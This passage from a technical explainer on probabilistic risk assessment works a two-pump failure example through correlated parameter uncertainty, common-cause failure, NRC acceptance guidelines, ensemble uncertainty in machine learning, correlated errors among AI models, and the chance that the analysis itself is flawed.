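In this calculation, the pumps still fail independently of each other once the rate is fixed, but the analyst's uncertainty about the rate applies to both. A common-cause failure, in which one event stops both pumps, is a separate problem, and Drouin and colleagues warn that accounting for either problem does not account for the other.

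### The result for the two pumps

Squaring a lognormal quantity gives another lognormal. Its median is the square of the old one, and σ doubles, here to 2.80. The median for the system is therefore 0.14 in a million, and the mean is

0.14 × exp(2.80²/2) ≈ 7.1 in a million

The shortcut multiplies the aid's one in a million by exp(σ²), with the original σ of 1.40, and squares the error factor, from 10 to 100. The 90% range is then 0.0014 to 14 in a million. The table shows how the answer would differ if each pump's rate came from its own independent data, with the same mean and error factor.

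| Failures per million demands | Separate data for each pump | Same data for both |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | 0.0054 | 0.0014 |
| Median | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Mean | 1.0 | 7.1 |
| 95th percentile | 3.7 | 14 |

So the aid's multiplication gives the correct mean only for the first column. In the second, the true figure still has a 76% chance of being below one in a million, but the other 24% includes values so much higher that they raise the mean sevenfold. With an error factor of 3, the mean would rise by a factor of only 1.6, and with an error factor of 30 it would rise by a factor of 72.

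Drouin and colleagues work through a similar case, a system of two motor-operated valves that fails only if both valves fail to open. Each valve has a mean failure probability of 1.5 in 1,000. The system's mean failure probability is 2.3 in a million if the correlation is ignored and 6.0 in a million, 2.7 times as high, if it is included. Including it also makes the variance 50.6 times as high, so the standard deviation is about seven times as high. The valves' failure probabilities are less uncertain than the pumps', with a spread roughly equivalent to an error factor of 5.

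The correlation also affects the decision about a third pump. Multiplying three rates of 1 in 1,000 gives one in a billion, so the third pump appears to make the system a thousand times safer. With one uncertain rate for all three, the mean is about 0.36 in a million, and the third pump makes the system only 20 times safer. PRA software can hide this kind of error. To save time, analysts often discard minimal cut sets below some cutoff, and Drouin and colleagues use one in a billion per year as an example. When the software multiplies the means, a cut set of three similar parts may fall below the cutoff even though its true mean is hundreds of times higher.

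For a whole plant, the effect is usually much smaller. EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008) reports that the effect added less than 10% to core damage frequency in several sample PRAs, since most of the risk came from cut sets without pairs of correlated parts. But EPRI also found that the effect can be large for particular accidents, such as two valves rupturing together. For parts with an error factor of 10, the increase in the total stays below 10% only if cut sets with two correlated parts make up less than about 2% of the risk, and in the pump example they make up all of it.

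The mean of 7.1 in a million is sensitive to the far end of the distribution. Half of it comes from the possibility that each pump fails more than 1.9% of the time, which has only about a one in 400 chance under the distribution. The simulation therefore needs many draws. The standard deviation of the results is about 50 times their mean, so with 10,000 draws the standard error of the mean (the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of draws) is still half of the mean. Reducing it to 5% of the mean takes a million draws. Drouin and colleagues suggest Latin hypercube sampling, which needs fewer draws because it divides each distribution into equally likely slices and draws from every slice.

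The other consequence is that a modest amount of data can help a lot. A pump that failed 1.9% of the time would fail nine or ten times in 500 starts. If the plant's records show 500 starts without a failure, updating the distribution will remove most of that upper tail and lower the mean. Without such records, much of the answer depends on assuming that a lognormal curve describes rates nobody has seen.

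### Why regulators compare the mean

US nuclear regulators usually compare the mean with their acceptance guidelines, which they wrote with means in mind. Drouin and colleagues trace the practice to a 1997 policy paper in which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff argued that the mean partly reflects the uncertainty, because a wider distribution generally has a higher mean. According to that paper, the mean in a typical PRA lies between the 70th and 80th percentiles, whereas the mean for the two pumps lies near the 92nd.

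Decision theory also favors the mean. For a single demand, the chance of failure is the average over all the rates that might be true, which is the mean. If a failure would cost $10 billion, the mean gives an expected loss of $71,000 per demand, compared with $1,400 using the median and $10,000 using the aid's figure. An analyst can also add means to get the mean of a sum, but can't add medians or 95th percentiles in this way.

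A mean alone is still a poor description of the pumps, because an engineer who reads "seven in a million" can't tell whether it comes from thousands of recorded starts or from a guess with a long tail. The 5th and 95th percentiles show which it is, but they reveal little about the most extreme rates. If the highest one percent of rates were ten times higher, the percentiles would hardly change, while the mean would rise a lot.

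How much of this work a plant has to do depends on the decision. NUREG-1855 describes three capability categories from the US standard for PRAs:

| Category | Inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| I | Point estimates, with a range or a discussion in words | Point estimate with an estimated range |
| II | Means and distributions for the significant inputs | Mean and range, with significant uncertainties carried through where the correlation matters |
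| III | Means and distributions for all inputs | Mean and full distribution, with all uncertainties carried through |

A basic event counts as significant if it contributes more than 0.5% of the calculated risk, or if the risk would more than double if the event were certain to happen. Each pump easily qualifies. Drouin and colleagues don't accept Category I where the state-of-knowledge correlation is important, so the pumps need at least Category II. The aid's bare "one in a million" would not meet even Category I, which requires a range and a reason for it.

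The 2022 edition of the standard removed the third category, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ANS Standards Committee publishes joint ASME/ANS standard* (2024), and the 2024 edition made only small changes.

### Spread among neural networks

Some AI aids don't build a fault tree. A neural network, for example, might predict pump failures directly from maintenance records and sensor readings. Its uncertain inputs are its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. Machine learning researchers carry uncertainty about the weights through to the prediction much as PRA analysts do with their own inputs. They produce many plausible versions of the network, run them on the same case and look at how far the predictions differ. The methods vary mainly in how they produce the versions.

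A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior over the weights and updates it with the training data to give a posterior. Each draw from the posterior is one version of the network, and the spread of their predictions represents the uncertainty that remains after training, given the prior and the design of the network. This approach is the most similar to the nuclear method, but the exact posterior is too hard to calculate for large networks. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) point out in *Position* that practical approximations often explore only the neighbourhood of one good solution.

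Dropout sampling takes less computation because the developer trains only one network, switching off random parts of it during training and again when it makes predictions. *CLEAR* (2025) describes this as another way to get an ensemble, with each random pattern of zeroed weights as a member. The spread of the predictions shows how much they depend on which parts are active, and some researchers interpret it as an approximation to the Bayesian posterior.

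To build a deep ensemble, the developer trains several networks of the same design on the same data and changes only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. The forecast is the average of the networks' predictions, and the spread of those predictions shows how much a prediction depends on the seed.

All three methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty by the same logic. *JUCAL* (2026) compares an ensemble whose members all give middling probabilities to several doctors who each say that they are too unsure to make a diagnosis. That is aleatory uncertainty. If the doctors are each confident of a different diagnosis, the uncertainty is epistemic. For a yes-or-no event, where pᵢ is the probability from member i and p̄ is the average, one common formula is

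p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the first term is the aleatory part and the second is the epistemic part. These terms are 0.25 and 0 if two members both predict 50%, and 0 and 0.25 if one predicts 0% and the other 100%.

This formula can make the epistemic share misleadingly small when the probabilities are tiny. Suppose the Monte Carlo results for the two pumps were predictions from an ensemble. Their 90% range spans a factor of 10,000, yet the formula attributes only 1.8% of the total uncertainty to the epistemic part. Another common version replaces the variances with entropy, a measure of unpredictability from information theory, and attributes about 30% to the epistemic part. An engineer who reads "98% of the uncertainty is irreducible" could easily conclude that more pump data would be a waste of money, even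 though it might change the estimate a hundredfold. For tiny probabilities, the percentiles are a better guide than either share.

### Does the spread measure what is unknown?

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, separated disagreement between models due to the random seed from disagreement due to the data. They trained ensembles on the original data and on randomly reweighted versions of it, which imitate collecting a different sample. Across four tasks with photographs, images of skin lesions and news articles, the data part was between 0.21 and 0.55 times as large as the seed part. An ordinary ensemble reproduced the seed part closely but could not capture the data part, because all its members had learned from the same examples. Jain and Bates see this as an explanation of why ensembles work well, since they capture the larger part.

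Jiménez and colleagues agree that a deep ensemble reflects only the randomness of training, but they consider the omission much more serious. Their main concern is bias, or error that every member shares. They tested an ensemble of ten networks on artificial data with a curve that was hard to learn in a region with almost no noise. All ten networks missed the curve in a similar way. Because they agreed, the epistemic estimate stayed low, and because their predictions missed the data, the aleatory estimate came out too high, so error due to ignorance was counted as randomness. They also trained 200 networks on 20 freshly generated datasets to measure how much predictions really vary. Every method they compared with this reference, including dropout and approximate Bayesian networks, gave an epistemic estimate that was too low.

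The two papers disagree less than they seem to. The reweighting in the first paper can't reveal bias, and its proof assumes that some setting of the weights would match reality, which Jain and Bates concede is doubtful for neural networks. Jiménez and colleagues advise developers of safety-critical systems to treat an estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a lower bound, and that seems the right reading for an engineer too.

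Researchers can test whether the spread matches the actual error, at least for common events. Hoarau (2026), in *Can we trust our models?*, calls a model epistemically calibrated if the variance among its members equals their average squared distance from the true frequency. Suppose two members give probabilities of 10% and 30% for a group of similar cases, a variance of 0.01. If the event happens in 20% of the cases, the average squared distance is also 0.01, so the spread matches the error. If it happens in 40%, the average squared distance is 0.05, five times the variance, so the spread understates the error.

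On this test, most of the Bayesian and ensemble methods did well on simple artificial data. On a standard set of small photographs, two dropout-style methods did best, while Bayesian logistic regression, almost perfect on the artificial data, was among the worst. It can only draw straight boundaries between categories, which suited the artificial data but not the photographs. So the quality of the spread depended on whether the model's assumptions fitted the problem, and nothing in the spread showed when they didn't. Hoarau's test also requires the true frequency in each group of similar predictions. For one-in-a-million failures, too few are observed to measure that frequency, a problem the calibration error shares.

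### Shared errors in ensembles and panels of models

Networks trained on the same data resemble the two pumps with one estimated failure rate. If the data are misleading, they mislead every member, and averaging can't remove an error that all members share. For M predictions whose errors have the same variance s² and a correlation of ρ with each other, the error of the average has variance

s² × [1 + (M − 1)ρ] / M

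When ρ is zero, this approaches zero as M grows. Otherwise it never falls below ρ × s², however many members the developer adds.

The same thing can happen when an engineer puts one question to several AI systems. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by three older models from different companies (GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 questions with known outcomes. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Averaging three equally good forecasts with that correlation reduces the error variance by 15%, compared with 67% if their errors were independent. The models' mistakes probably overlap less than the correlation suggests, because Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1). An unlikely outcome therefore produces a large error in the same direction for every forecaster, even one who gave the true probability.

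Multiple-choice tests avoid that problem, and they also show strongly shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Better models may not solve this, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among more accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or basic design.

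If three AI aids all quote one in a million for the pumps, they most likely all multiplied the same two numbers, so their agreement is almost no evidence that the pumps fail independently. The engineer would learn more from one aid that had separate failure records for each pump.

### What the range leaves out

The range from 0.0014 to 14 in a million covers only parameter uncertainty. It depends on the fault tree being right, the data applying to these pumps and the lognormal curve fitting. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's training text *Web-based Course on NUREG-1855* (2017) gives a real example of how such assumptions fail. Concentrated boric acid badly damaged the top of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In some other cases of leaking acid, engineers knew about the leak but greatly underestimated the corrosion because they had misjudged what kind of leak it was.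 A distribution around their assumed corrosion rate would have contained the same mistake.

In the pump example, small changes to the fault tree can move the answer out of the range. Adding the shared valve, which sticks once in 100,000 demands, raises the mean to about 17 in a million. Adding a fault that stops both pumps once in 10,000 demands would instead raise it to about 107 in a million.

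## Testing the result against other models and assumptions

More Monte Carlo draws would never have revealed the missing valve or shared fault. To find out how much the fault tree affects the result, an analyst has to change the tree and recalculate. There are too many possible changes to test them all, so nuclear analysts concentrate on those that could reverse the decision.

### Finding the assumptions that matter

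Drouin and colleagues divide this work into two steps. The analyst first lists the sources of model uncertainty, with the assumption that the PRA makes about each, and keeps those that are relevant to the decision. The analyst then notes which part of the PRA each one affects and whether the assumption errs on the side of caution, and drops any that clearly can't matter. In the second step, the analyst recalculates the result under alternatives to the remaining assumptions. An assumption is "key" if a credible alternative could change how the result compares with the acceptance guideline.

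The recalculation depends on where the assumption enters the model. Drouin and colleagues distinguish four cases, which all occur in the pump example:

| The assumption affects | Pump example |
|---|---|
| One basic event | How often the shared valve sticks |
| Several basic events | The failure rate that applies to both pumps |
| The logic of the tree | Whether the plant needs one pump or two |
| A combination of these | Shared faults together with a sticking valve |

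Analysts also need to agree on what makes an alternative credible. In Regulatory Guide 1.174 (2018), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses the definition from the US standard for PRAs. The technical community must broadly accept the alternative, and its basis must be at least as sound as that of the original assumption. The NRC doesn't want an exhaustive or arbitrary search. Limiting the search this way keeps the work manageable, but it can exclude a minority view that later proves right. It excludes very few alternatives for the pumps, because they share a power supply. The assumption that they fail independently therefore has a weak basis, and almost any model with shared faults has a better one.

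### NRC's acceptance guidelines

Regulatory Guide 1.174 applies when a plant's owner wants to change something that the plant's licence depends on. NRC compares the calculated increase in core damage frequency with these limits:

| Increase per reactor per year | NRC's response |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | Considers the change, usually without a calculation of the plant's total |
| 1 to 10 in a million | Considers the change only if the total is below 100 in a million |
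| Above 10 in a million | Does not normally consider the change |

A second set of limits, each ten times lower, covers large early releases, accidents in which radioactive material escapes before emergency measures can protect people nearby. A change must satisfy both sets, comply with the regulations, preserve safety margins and layered defences, and come with a plan for monitoring its effects.

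The aid's "one in a million" can't be compared directly with the first limit in the table, though they look similar. The aid's figure is the chance that a backup system fails on one demand, while the limit is for damage to the reactor core over a year.

The NRC describes the limits as approximate and reviews a proposal more closely the nearer it comes to one. An owner can argue that a result slightly above a limit reflects cautious assumptions. But owners who approve their own changes may not treat a limit as met if the calculated result exceeds it.

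The 2018 text is Revision 3, the latest revision in NRC's list *Power Reactors (Division 1)* as updated in February 2026. NRC has drafted a fourth revision as part of a separate rulemaking, but the list did not include it.

NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, would make calculated risk matter in more decisions. Owners can already make some plant changes without prior approval if the increase in accident frequency and equipment malfunctions is no more than minimal, but the 1999 version of the rule did not let them use PRA results to show this. Under the proposal, they could use calculated changes in core damage and large early release frequency if NRC had accepted the PRA model in an earlier application and the model covered the whole change. They could also switch to new analysis methods without a separate review if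 NRC had approved their programme for checking such methods.

The final rule was due in December 2026, according to NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), a set of slides for a public meeting. NRC also asked for comments on whether the new use of risk results would work for digital systems, where shared faults are a particular concern because two copies of the same program contain the same bugs.

### Common-cause failure in the pump example

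Suppose the plant also has an older backup that almost never fails, and its owner wants to retire it and rely on the two pumps. As in the earlier event tree, the main cooling fails once in ten years, and operators fail to restore cooling in time one time in ten. The increase in core damage frequency per year is then about one hundredth of the probability that the pump system fails on demand. With the aid's figure, the increase is 0.01 in a million per year, one hundredth of the NRC's first limit.

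The simplest way to include common-cause failures is the beta-factor model, which divides each pump's failures into two groups. A share β comes from causes that disable both pumps, and the remaining failures affect one pump only. If each pump fails with probability x, the system fails with probability

βx + (1 − β)²x²

The first term is a shared failure, and the second is two separate failures on the same demand. The mean of x is 1 in 1,000, and the mean of x² is 7.1 in a million because one uncertain rate applies to both pumps. The mean for the system is therefore

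β × 10⁻³ + (1 − β)² × 7.1 × 10⁻⁶

| Model | System failures per million demands | Added core damage per million reactor years |
|---|---|---|
| The aid's multiplication | 1 | 0.01 |
| One uncertain rate, no shared faults | 7.1 | 0.07 |
| β = 1% | 17 | 0.17 |
| β = 5% | 56 | 0.56 |
| β = 10% | 106 | 1.06 |
| Plant needs both pumps, no shared faults | 2,000 | 20 |

If only one pump failure in 20 has a shared cause (β = 5%), the system fails 56 times as often as the aid estimated. The 90% range rises from between 0.0014 and 14 in a million to between 1.9 and 200 in a million, and the chance that the true figure is below one in a million falls from 76% to about 2%.

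β is a key assumption because at 10% the increase is over NRC's first limit, which it crosses when β is about 9.4%. The engineer therefore needs good evidence that β is well below 9.4%, but not its exact value. A sticking valve adds 0.1 in a million per year and isn't key by itself. But with β at 9%, the increase is 0.96 in a million per year and the valve takes it over the limit, which the engineer would miss by testing one assumption at a time.

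Whether the increase exceeds the limit can depend on how a "share" is defined. NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, lists both the beta-factor model and the alpha-factor model, which counts failure events instead of failed pumps. Suppose that of 100 events, 95 stopped one pump and five stopped both. Five percent of the events were shared, but they account for 10 of the 105 pump failures, so β is 9.5%. An analyst who entered 5% as β would get 56 in a million instead of 101 and wrongly conclude that the increase was below the limit.

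The handbook's remaining model, the multiple Greek letter model, has extra parameters for groups of three or more components, which matter when deciding whether to add a third pump. If shared faults always stop all three pumps and β is 5%, a third pump of the same type reduces the failure probability only from 56 to 50 in a million. If only half of the shared faults also stop the third pump, the probability falls to about 26 in a million. A third pump of a different make with its own power supply could reduce it much further.

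Whether the plant needs one pump or two has an even larger effect. If it needs both, the increase is 20 in a million per year, which NRC would not normally consider. El-Shanawany reports a similar pattern in *Propagating Uncertainty in Phenomenological Analysis into Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, summarizing earlier case studies of the conditions for success in backup feedwater systems. In those studies, model uncertainty was orders of magnitude larger than parameter uncertainty.

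That finding covers a few case studies and may not hold for every system. The answer also depends on the method of comparison. In the pump example, the original parameter range spans a factor of 10,000, while changing the model to require both pumps raises the mean by a factor of about 280. But that entire range lies below NRC's first limit, and the model change takes the result past two limits.

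When an assumption proves key, the owner can refine the analysis, for example by calculating how much water the reactor needs. Drouin and colleagues also list changing the proposal, adding protective measures and monitoring performance as options. The NRC accepts a proposal designed so that the main uncertainties no longer affect the decision. Here, the owner could keep the old backup.

### Which parts of the model matter most

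PRA software usually ranks basic events by importance. **Fussell-Vesely importance** is the share of the risk that involves a given event. For a small tree like this one, it is the fraction of the risk that would disappear if the event never happened:

(P − P with the event impossible) / P

**Risk achievement worth** is the factor by which the risk would rise if the event were certain:

P with the event certain / P

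With β at 5%, P is 56.4 in a million, of which shared faults contribute 50. Separate failures contribute the other 6.4.

| Event | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|
| Shared fault stops both pumps | 0.89 | 18,000 |
| One pump fails by itself | 0.11 | 18 |

The first column shows where an improvement would help most, and the second shows which protection would raise the plant's risk most if it were lost. Risk achievement worth also gives a quick test for key assumptions. If the risk multiplied by this value is still below the guideline, no value for that one probability can raise the result above it.

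The risk achievement worth of 18 understates how much a pump failure raises the risk in practice, because it covers only failures whose cause doesn't affect the other pump. If an operator sees one pump fail and doesn't know why, the cause may be shared, and the chance that the other pump fails too is about 5.6%. If the failures were fully independent, that chance would be 0.1%.

A fault's importance depends on what else is in the fault tree. El-Shanawany works through a tree with two pumps that each fail once in 1,000 demands, as in the pump example, and a shared fault that stops both once in 10,000. The tree also includes an operator who may fail to act in time, a motorized valve and storage tanks. The probability of both pumps failing separately is again one in a million, but the whole system fails about once in 500 demands. The shared fault accounts for only 5% of those failures, because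 the operator and the valve cause most of them.

Cautious inputs can also distort the ranking. El-Shanawany's first calculation assumed that the operator had three hours to act and put the chance of error at 1 in 1,000, which made the operator the largest contributor. Allowing for the possibility of more time reduced the average chance of error to 0.65 in 1,000, and the valve became the largest contributor. (The results table uses 0.44 instead, but the order is the same with either value.) An owner who relied on the first ranking might have spent money on training when a better valve would have reduced the risk more. NRC gives a similar warning about adding a cautious fire or earthquake analysis to a realistic analysis of other accidents.

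**Sobol indices**, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure which uncertain inputs cause the spread in the result. For a result Y and an input X, the first-order index is

variance of (mean of Y given X) / variance of Y

To calculate the index for an input X, the analyst fixes X at one value, averages the output Y over all the other inputs, and repeats this for other values of X. If the averages vary a lot, X has a high index. A total-effect index also includes the variation that X causes in combination with other inputs. The formula assumes that the inputs are independent.

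Suppose β is equally likely to be 1%, 5% or 10%, and the pump failure rate has the same lognormal distribution as before. On a logarithmic scale, the pump failure rate accounts for about 70% of the variance in the system's failure probability, and β for about 29%. On an ordinary scale, the failure rate accounts for 95% and β for 1%, because a few extremely high failure rates dominate the variance. An engineer should therefore ask which scale the analyst used.

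Fussell-Vesely importance and Sobol indices can rank the same fault very differently. If analysts knew the exact probability of a shared fault, its Sobol index would be zero, even if it caused 89% of the risk. Its high Fussell-Vesely importance would show that the fault was worth repairing, while its Sobol index would show that further research on its probability was unnecessary. Neither measure can reveal a problem with the tree's structure unless the analyst includes alternative structures as an input.

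### Whether to average the models

Suppose the engineer gives equal weight to the three values of β. The average failure probability is 60 in a million, and the increase in core damage frequency is 0.6 in a million per year, which is below NRC's first limit. The engineer then gives a small weight w to the possibility that the plant needs both pumps. In failures per million demands, the average becomes

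(1 − w) × 60 + w × 2,000

The increase reaches the limit when w is about 2%.

Supporters of averaging can point out that the owner has to make one decision. Given everything the engineer believes, the chance of failure is an average over the models and over the failure rates. Leaving out the two-pump model is also a subjective judgement, because it gives that model a weight of zero. NRC's example of good practice is earthquake hazard, where analysts assign probabilities to rival hypotheses about how often strong shaking occurs.

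The best argument for reporting results separately is that the choice of weights alone can determine the answer. An engineer who gives the two-pump model a weight of 1% finds the proposal below the limit, and one who gives it 3% finds it above, though they agree on every other number. Pump test data can't settle which weight is right. Averaging also hides the question of whether the plant needs one pump or two, which a better cooling calculation might answer. Finally, weights that add up to 100% imply that one of the listed models is right.

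NRC uses both approaches. It compares the guidelines with mean values that include any model uncertainty the PRA represents explicitly, and it expects sensitivity studies for other key assumptions. Even when a PRA uses weights, NRC considers it important to understand the effect of each model choice, because the weights are subjective.

For the pumps, averaging over β seems reasonable if failure records support the weights. The one-or-two-pump question should stay separate until someone has done the cooling calculation. If the owner must decide before then, the engineer can report both results and the 2% crossing point. People who disagree about the exact weight may still agree on whether it is above or below 2%.

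### When use differs from testing

Machine learning developers face a similar problem, called distribution shift, when the cases in use differ from the training and test data. The mix of cases may change while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same, or the relation itself may change.

Suppose, in a variation on the pump example, that an AI aid learned from a fleet where one pump start in ten happened in frost. Each pump fails 0.5 times in 1,000 starts in mild weather and 5.5 times in 1,000 in frost, so the fleet average is still 1 in 1,000. At a colder plant, where half of the starts happen in frost, the average is 3 in 1,000.

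Frost is also a shared cause of pump failure. Suppose the pumps fail independently in any given weather. In the original fleet, both fail on 0.9 × 0.5² + 0.1 × 5.5² = 3.25 demands in a million. At the colder plant, both fail on about 15 in a million. So even if the original fleet's figure of 1 in 1,000 per pump was exact, squaring it gives 1 in a million, which is about 15 times too low for the colder plant.

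If only the mix has changed, developers can correct for it by reweighting the test cases, much as importance sampling reweights simulated runs. Each case gets a weight equal to its probability in use divided by its probability in the test data. Frost cases would count five times as much as before, and mild cases about 0.56 times as much. Reweighting fails if the test data contain no frost cases, or if the relation has changed, perhaps because the colder plant uses a lubricant that thickens at low temperatures.

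An engineer can check for a change in the mix of conditions without waiting for a failure, by comparing the plant's temperatures, pump ages and test intervals with those in the training data. A change in the relation between those conditions and failure is harder to detect, because the engineer needs outcomes to see it, and when the probability is tiny, the outcomes hardly ever include a failure. Good calibration on familiar cases gives little assurance about new ones. Shen's confidence thresholds, for example, failed on new questions.

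### Equally accurate models that disagree

Several models can fit the same data equally well and still give different answers for a new case. Machine learning researchers call this underspecification. Suppose that in a fleet's records, older pumps always vibrate more. One model predicts failure from age and another from vibration, and both match the records. For a new pump that vibrates heavily, the age model might predict one failure in 10,000 starts, and the vibration model might predict one in 100. More test cases from the same fleet wouldn't show which model is right, because age and vibration rise together there too.

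A developer can look for this problem by training many models, keeping all those whose accuracy is close to the best, and comparing their predictions for the plant's own pumps. Changing only the random seed is a weak version of this test, so the developer should also vary the training data, the input variables and the network's design. The developer should again compare tiny probabilities as ratios.

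If the models disagree, the engineer can look for cases where their predictions differ, such as old pumps that run smoothly or new ones that vibrate. A bench test that makes a new pump vibrate might be more useful than thousands more routine records. Agreement is less informative, because the models may share a mistake.

### Rerunning an analysis that an AI system built

When an AI aid has built the fault tree, its choices are also modelling assumptions. The engineer can rerun the analysis with another AI model, a different prompt, or a fault tree drawn by someone else. Each run should start in a fresh session with the same plant documents, and the engineer should save the tree as well as the final number.

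It helps to try every combination instead of changing one thing at a time. Suppose two AI models each receive two prompts, one asking for the failure probability and the other also asking for causes that could disable both pumps. The results might look like this:

| | Plain prompt | Prompt about shared causes |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Model B | 1 in a million | 100 in a million |

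On a logarithmic scale, the choice of AI model, the prompt, and the interaction between the two each account for a third of the variance. An engineer who started from model A with the plain prompt and changed only the model or only the prompt would have got one in a million every time, and might have concluded that the figure was robust.

Taking a majority vote here would be a mistake. Three runs agree, but the fourth may be the only one that included a real shared power supply. The runs also aren't independent, since different companies' models often share errors. The engineer should compare the trees, check each additional failure cause, including the shared power supply, against the plant's drawings, and put only the real ones into a single tree.

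The engineer should also check the aid's method, since some AI systems in the tests by Ran and colleagues kept using a formula that no longer applied. The engineer can tell the aid that both pumps draw power from one supply, or that the plant needs both of them, and see whether the formula changes as well as the answer. If the plant needs both pumps, an aid that still multiplies the two failure rates is calculating the chance that both fail, when it should be calculating the chance that at least one does.

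## Allowing for missing scenarios and errors in the analysis

If shared causes account for 5% of pump failures, the two-pump system fails on about 56 demands in a million. That figure allows for uncertainty about the pumps' failure rate, and the engineer has recalculated it under other models. But the calculations cover only the models somebody thought of, and the results depend on nobody having made a mistake. When the calculated probability is tiny, the chance that the analysis missed something or contains an error can matter more than everything in the calculation.

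### When the argument may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is really the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound". Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

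The report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, which it puts at one in a billion. Suppose the argument looks solid, with only a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and the catastrophe would still have only a one in 1,000 chance of happening if the argument were flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds about one in a million to the total probability, a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than one-in-a-billion bad luck. The same doubts would hardly change an estimate of 10%. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) describes this gap as the difference between the confidence an argument gives and the confidence it deserves.

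Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other kinds of careful work, and these make it hard to believe that a long risk analysis has less than a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model put the rate at between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff got the dose wrong in about 1 to 2% of cases. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. These rates are not estimates of P(not A), because many such errors would not change a conclusion.

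Ord and colleagues also think that the usual distinction between model and parameter uncertainty leaves out two sources of error, slips in the calculation and failures of the background theory. They therefore split A into three parts:

P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

T means that the theory is adequate for the purpose, M that the model is adequate, and C that the calculation is correct. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he estimated the age of the Earth from its loss of heat, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay generates new heat. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the physics but left a reaction of one lithium isotope out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

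For the pumps, the theory includes the assumption that they fail at a stable rate, the model is the fault tree, and the calculation is the arithmetic. If an engineer is 99.9% sure of the theory, 99% sure of the tree and 99.9% sure of the arithmetic, P(A) is 98.8%. Most of the remaining 1.2% comes from doubt about the tree, so rechecking the arithmetic would achieve little.

### The argument applied to particle colliders

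Ord and colleagues tested their approach on fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, for example by creating a black hole or a clump of "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. For an earlier collider, the RHIC at Brookhaven, physicists had put the probability of a strange-matter disaster below 2 in a billion per year. They based this on cosmic rays, which cause similar collisions in space without destroying the stars. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step has a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument has a 0.3% chance of containing a flaw, which is far higher than 2 in a billion.

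After the RHIC had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the wider argument. People can only observe a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Their corrected limit on the risk, below one in a trillion per year, was lower than the original.

The safety case for CERN's Large Hadron Collider used three arguments in series. Any black holes the collider made should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should keep their electric charge, in which case black holes made by cosmic rays would already have done any damage the collider's could do. If they lose their charge, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail, and Ord and colleagues praise this design.

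Ord and colleagues still concluded that the safety report should not be the last word. Destroying the Earth would have killed at least 6.5 billion people. If society accepted at most 1,000 expected deaths, P(X | not A) × P(not A) would have to be below 1.5 in 10 million. With a one in 10,000 chance that the safety case was unsound, the chance of disaster in that event would have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument for so low a figure. A physicist could reply that a flaw in a proof of safety doesn't make the collider dangerous, so the chance may be lower than 0.15%. The formula identifies P(X | not A) as the number in dispute but can't settle its value.

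### The pump example

Suppose that if the analysis of the pumps is unsound, the system fails on 1% of demands. That would be the average if one unsound analysis in 100 missed a fault that stops the water every time, such as a valve that a maintenance crew left shut, and the rest missed nothing serious. The middle column of the table uses this value, and the other columns use different guesses.

| Chance that the analysis is unsound | 0.1% failures if unsound | 1% failures if unsound | 10% failures if unsound |
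|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 57 | 66 | 160 |
| 1% | 65 | 160 | 1,100 |
| 10% | 150 | 1,100 | 10,000 |

*System failures per million demands, starting from 56 and rounded to two figures.*

In the earlier example of retiring the old backup, a failure probability of 56 in a million added 0.56 in a million per year to the core damage frequency, which is below NRC's first limit. With a 1% chance that the analysis is unsound, the increase is about 1.6 in a million per year. With a 10% chance, it is about 11 in a million, which is high enough that NRC would not normally consider the change. The increase reaches the first limit when the chance of an unsound analysis is about 0.44%. Few engineers could honestly put the chance below that for a fault tree that an AI aid drew up in a few minutes.

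### Objections to the formula

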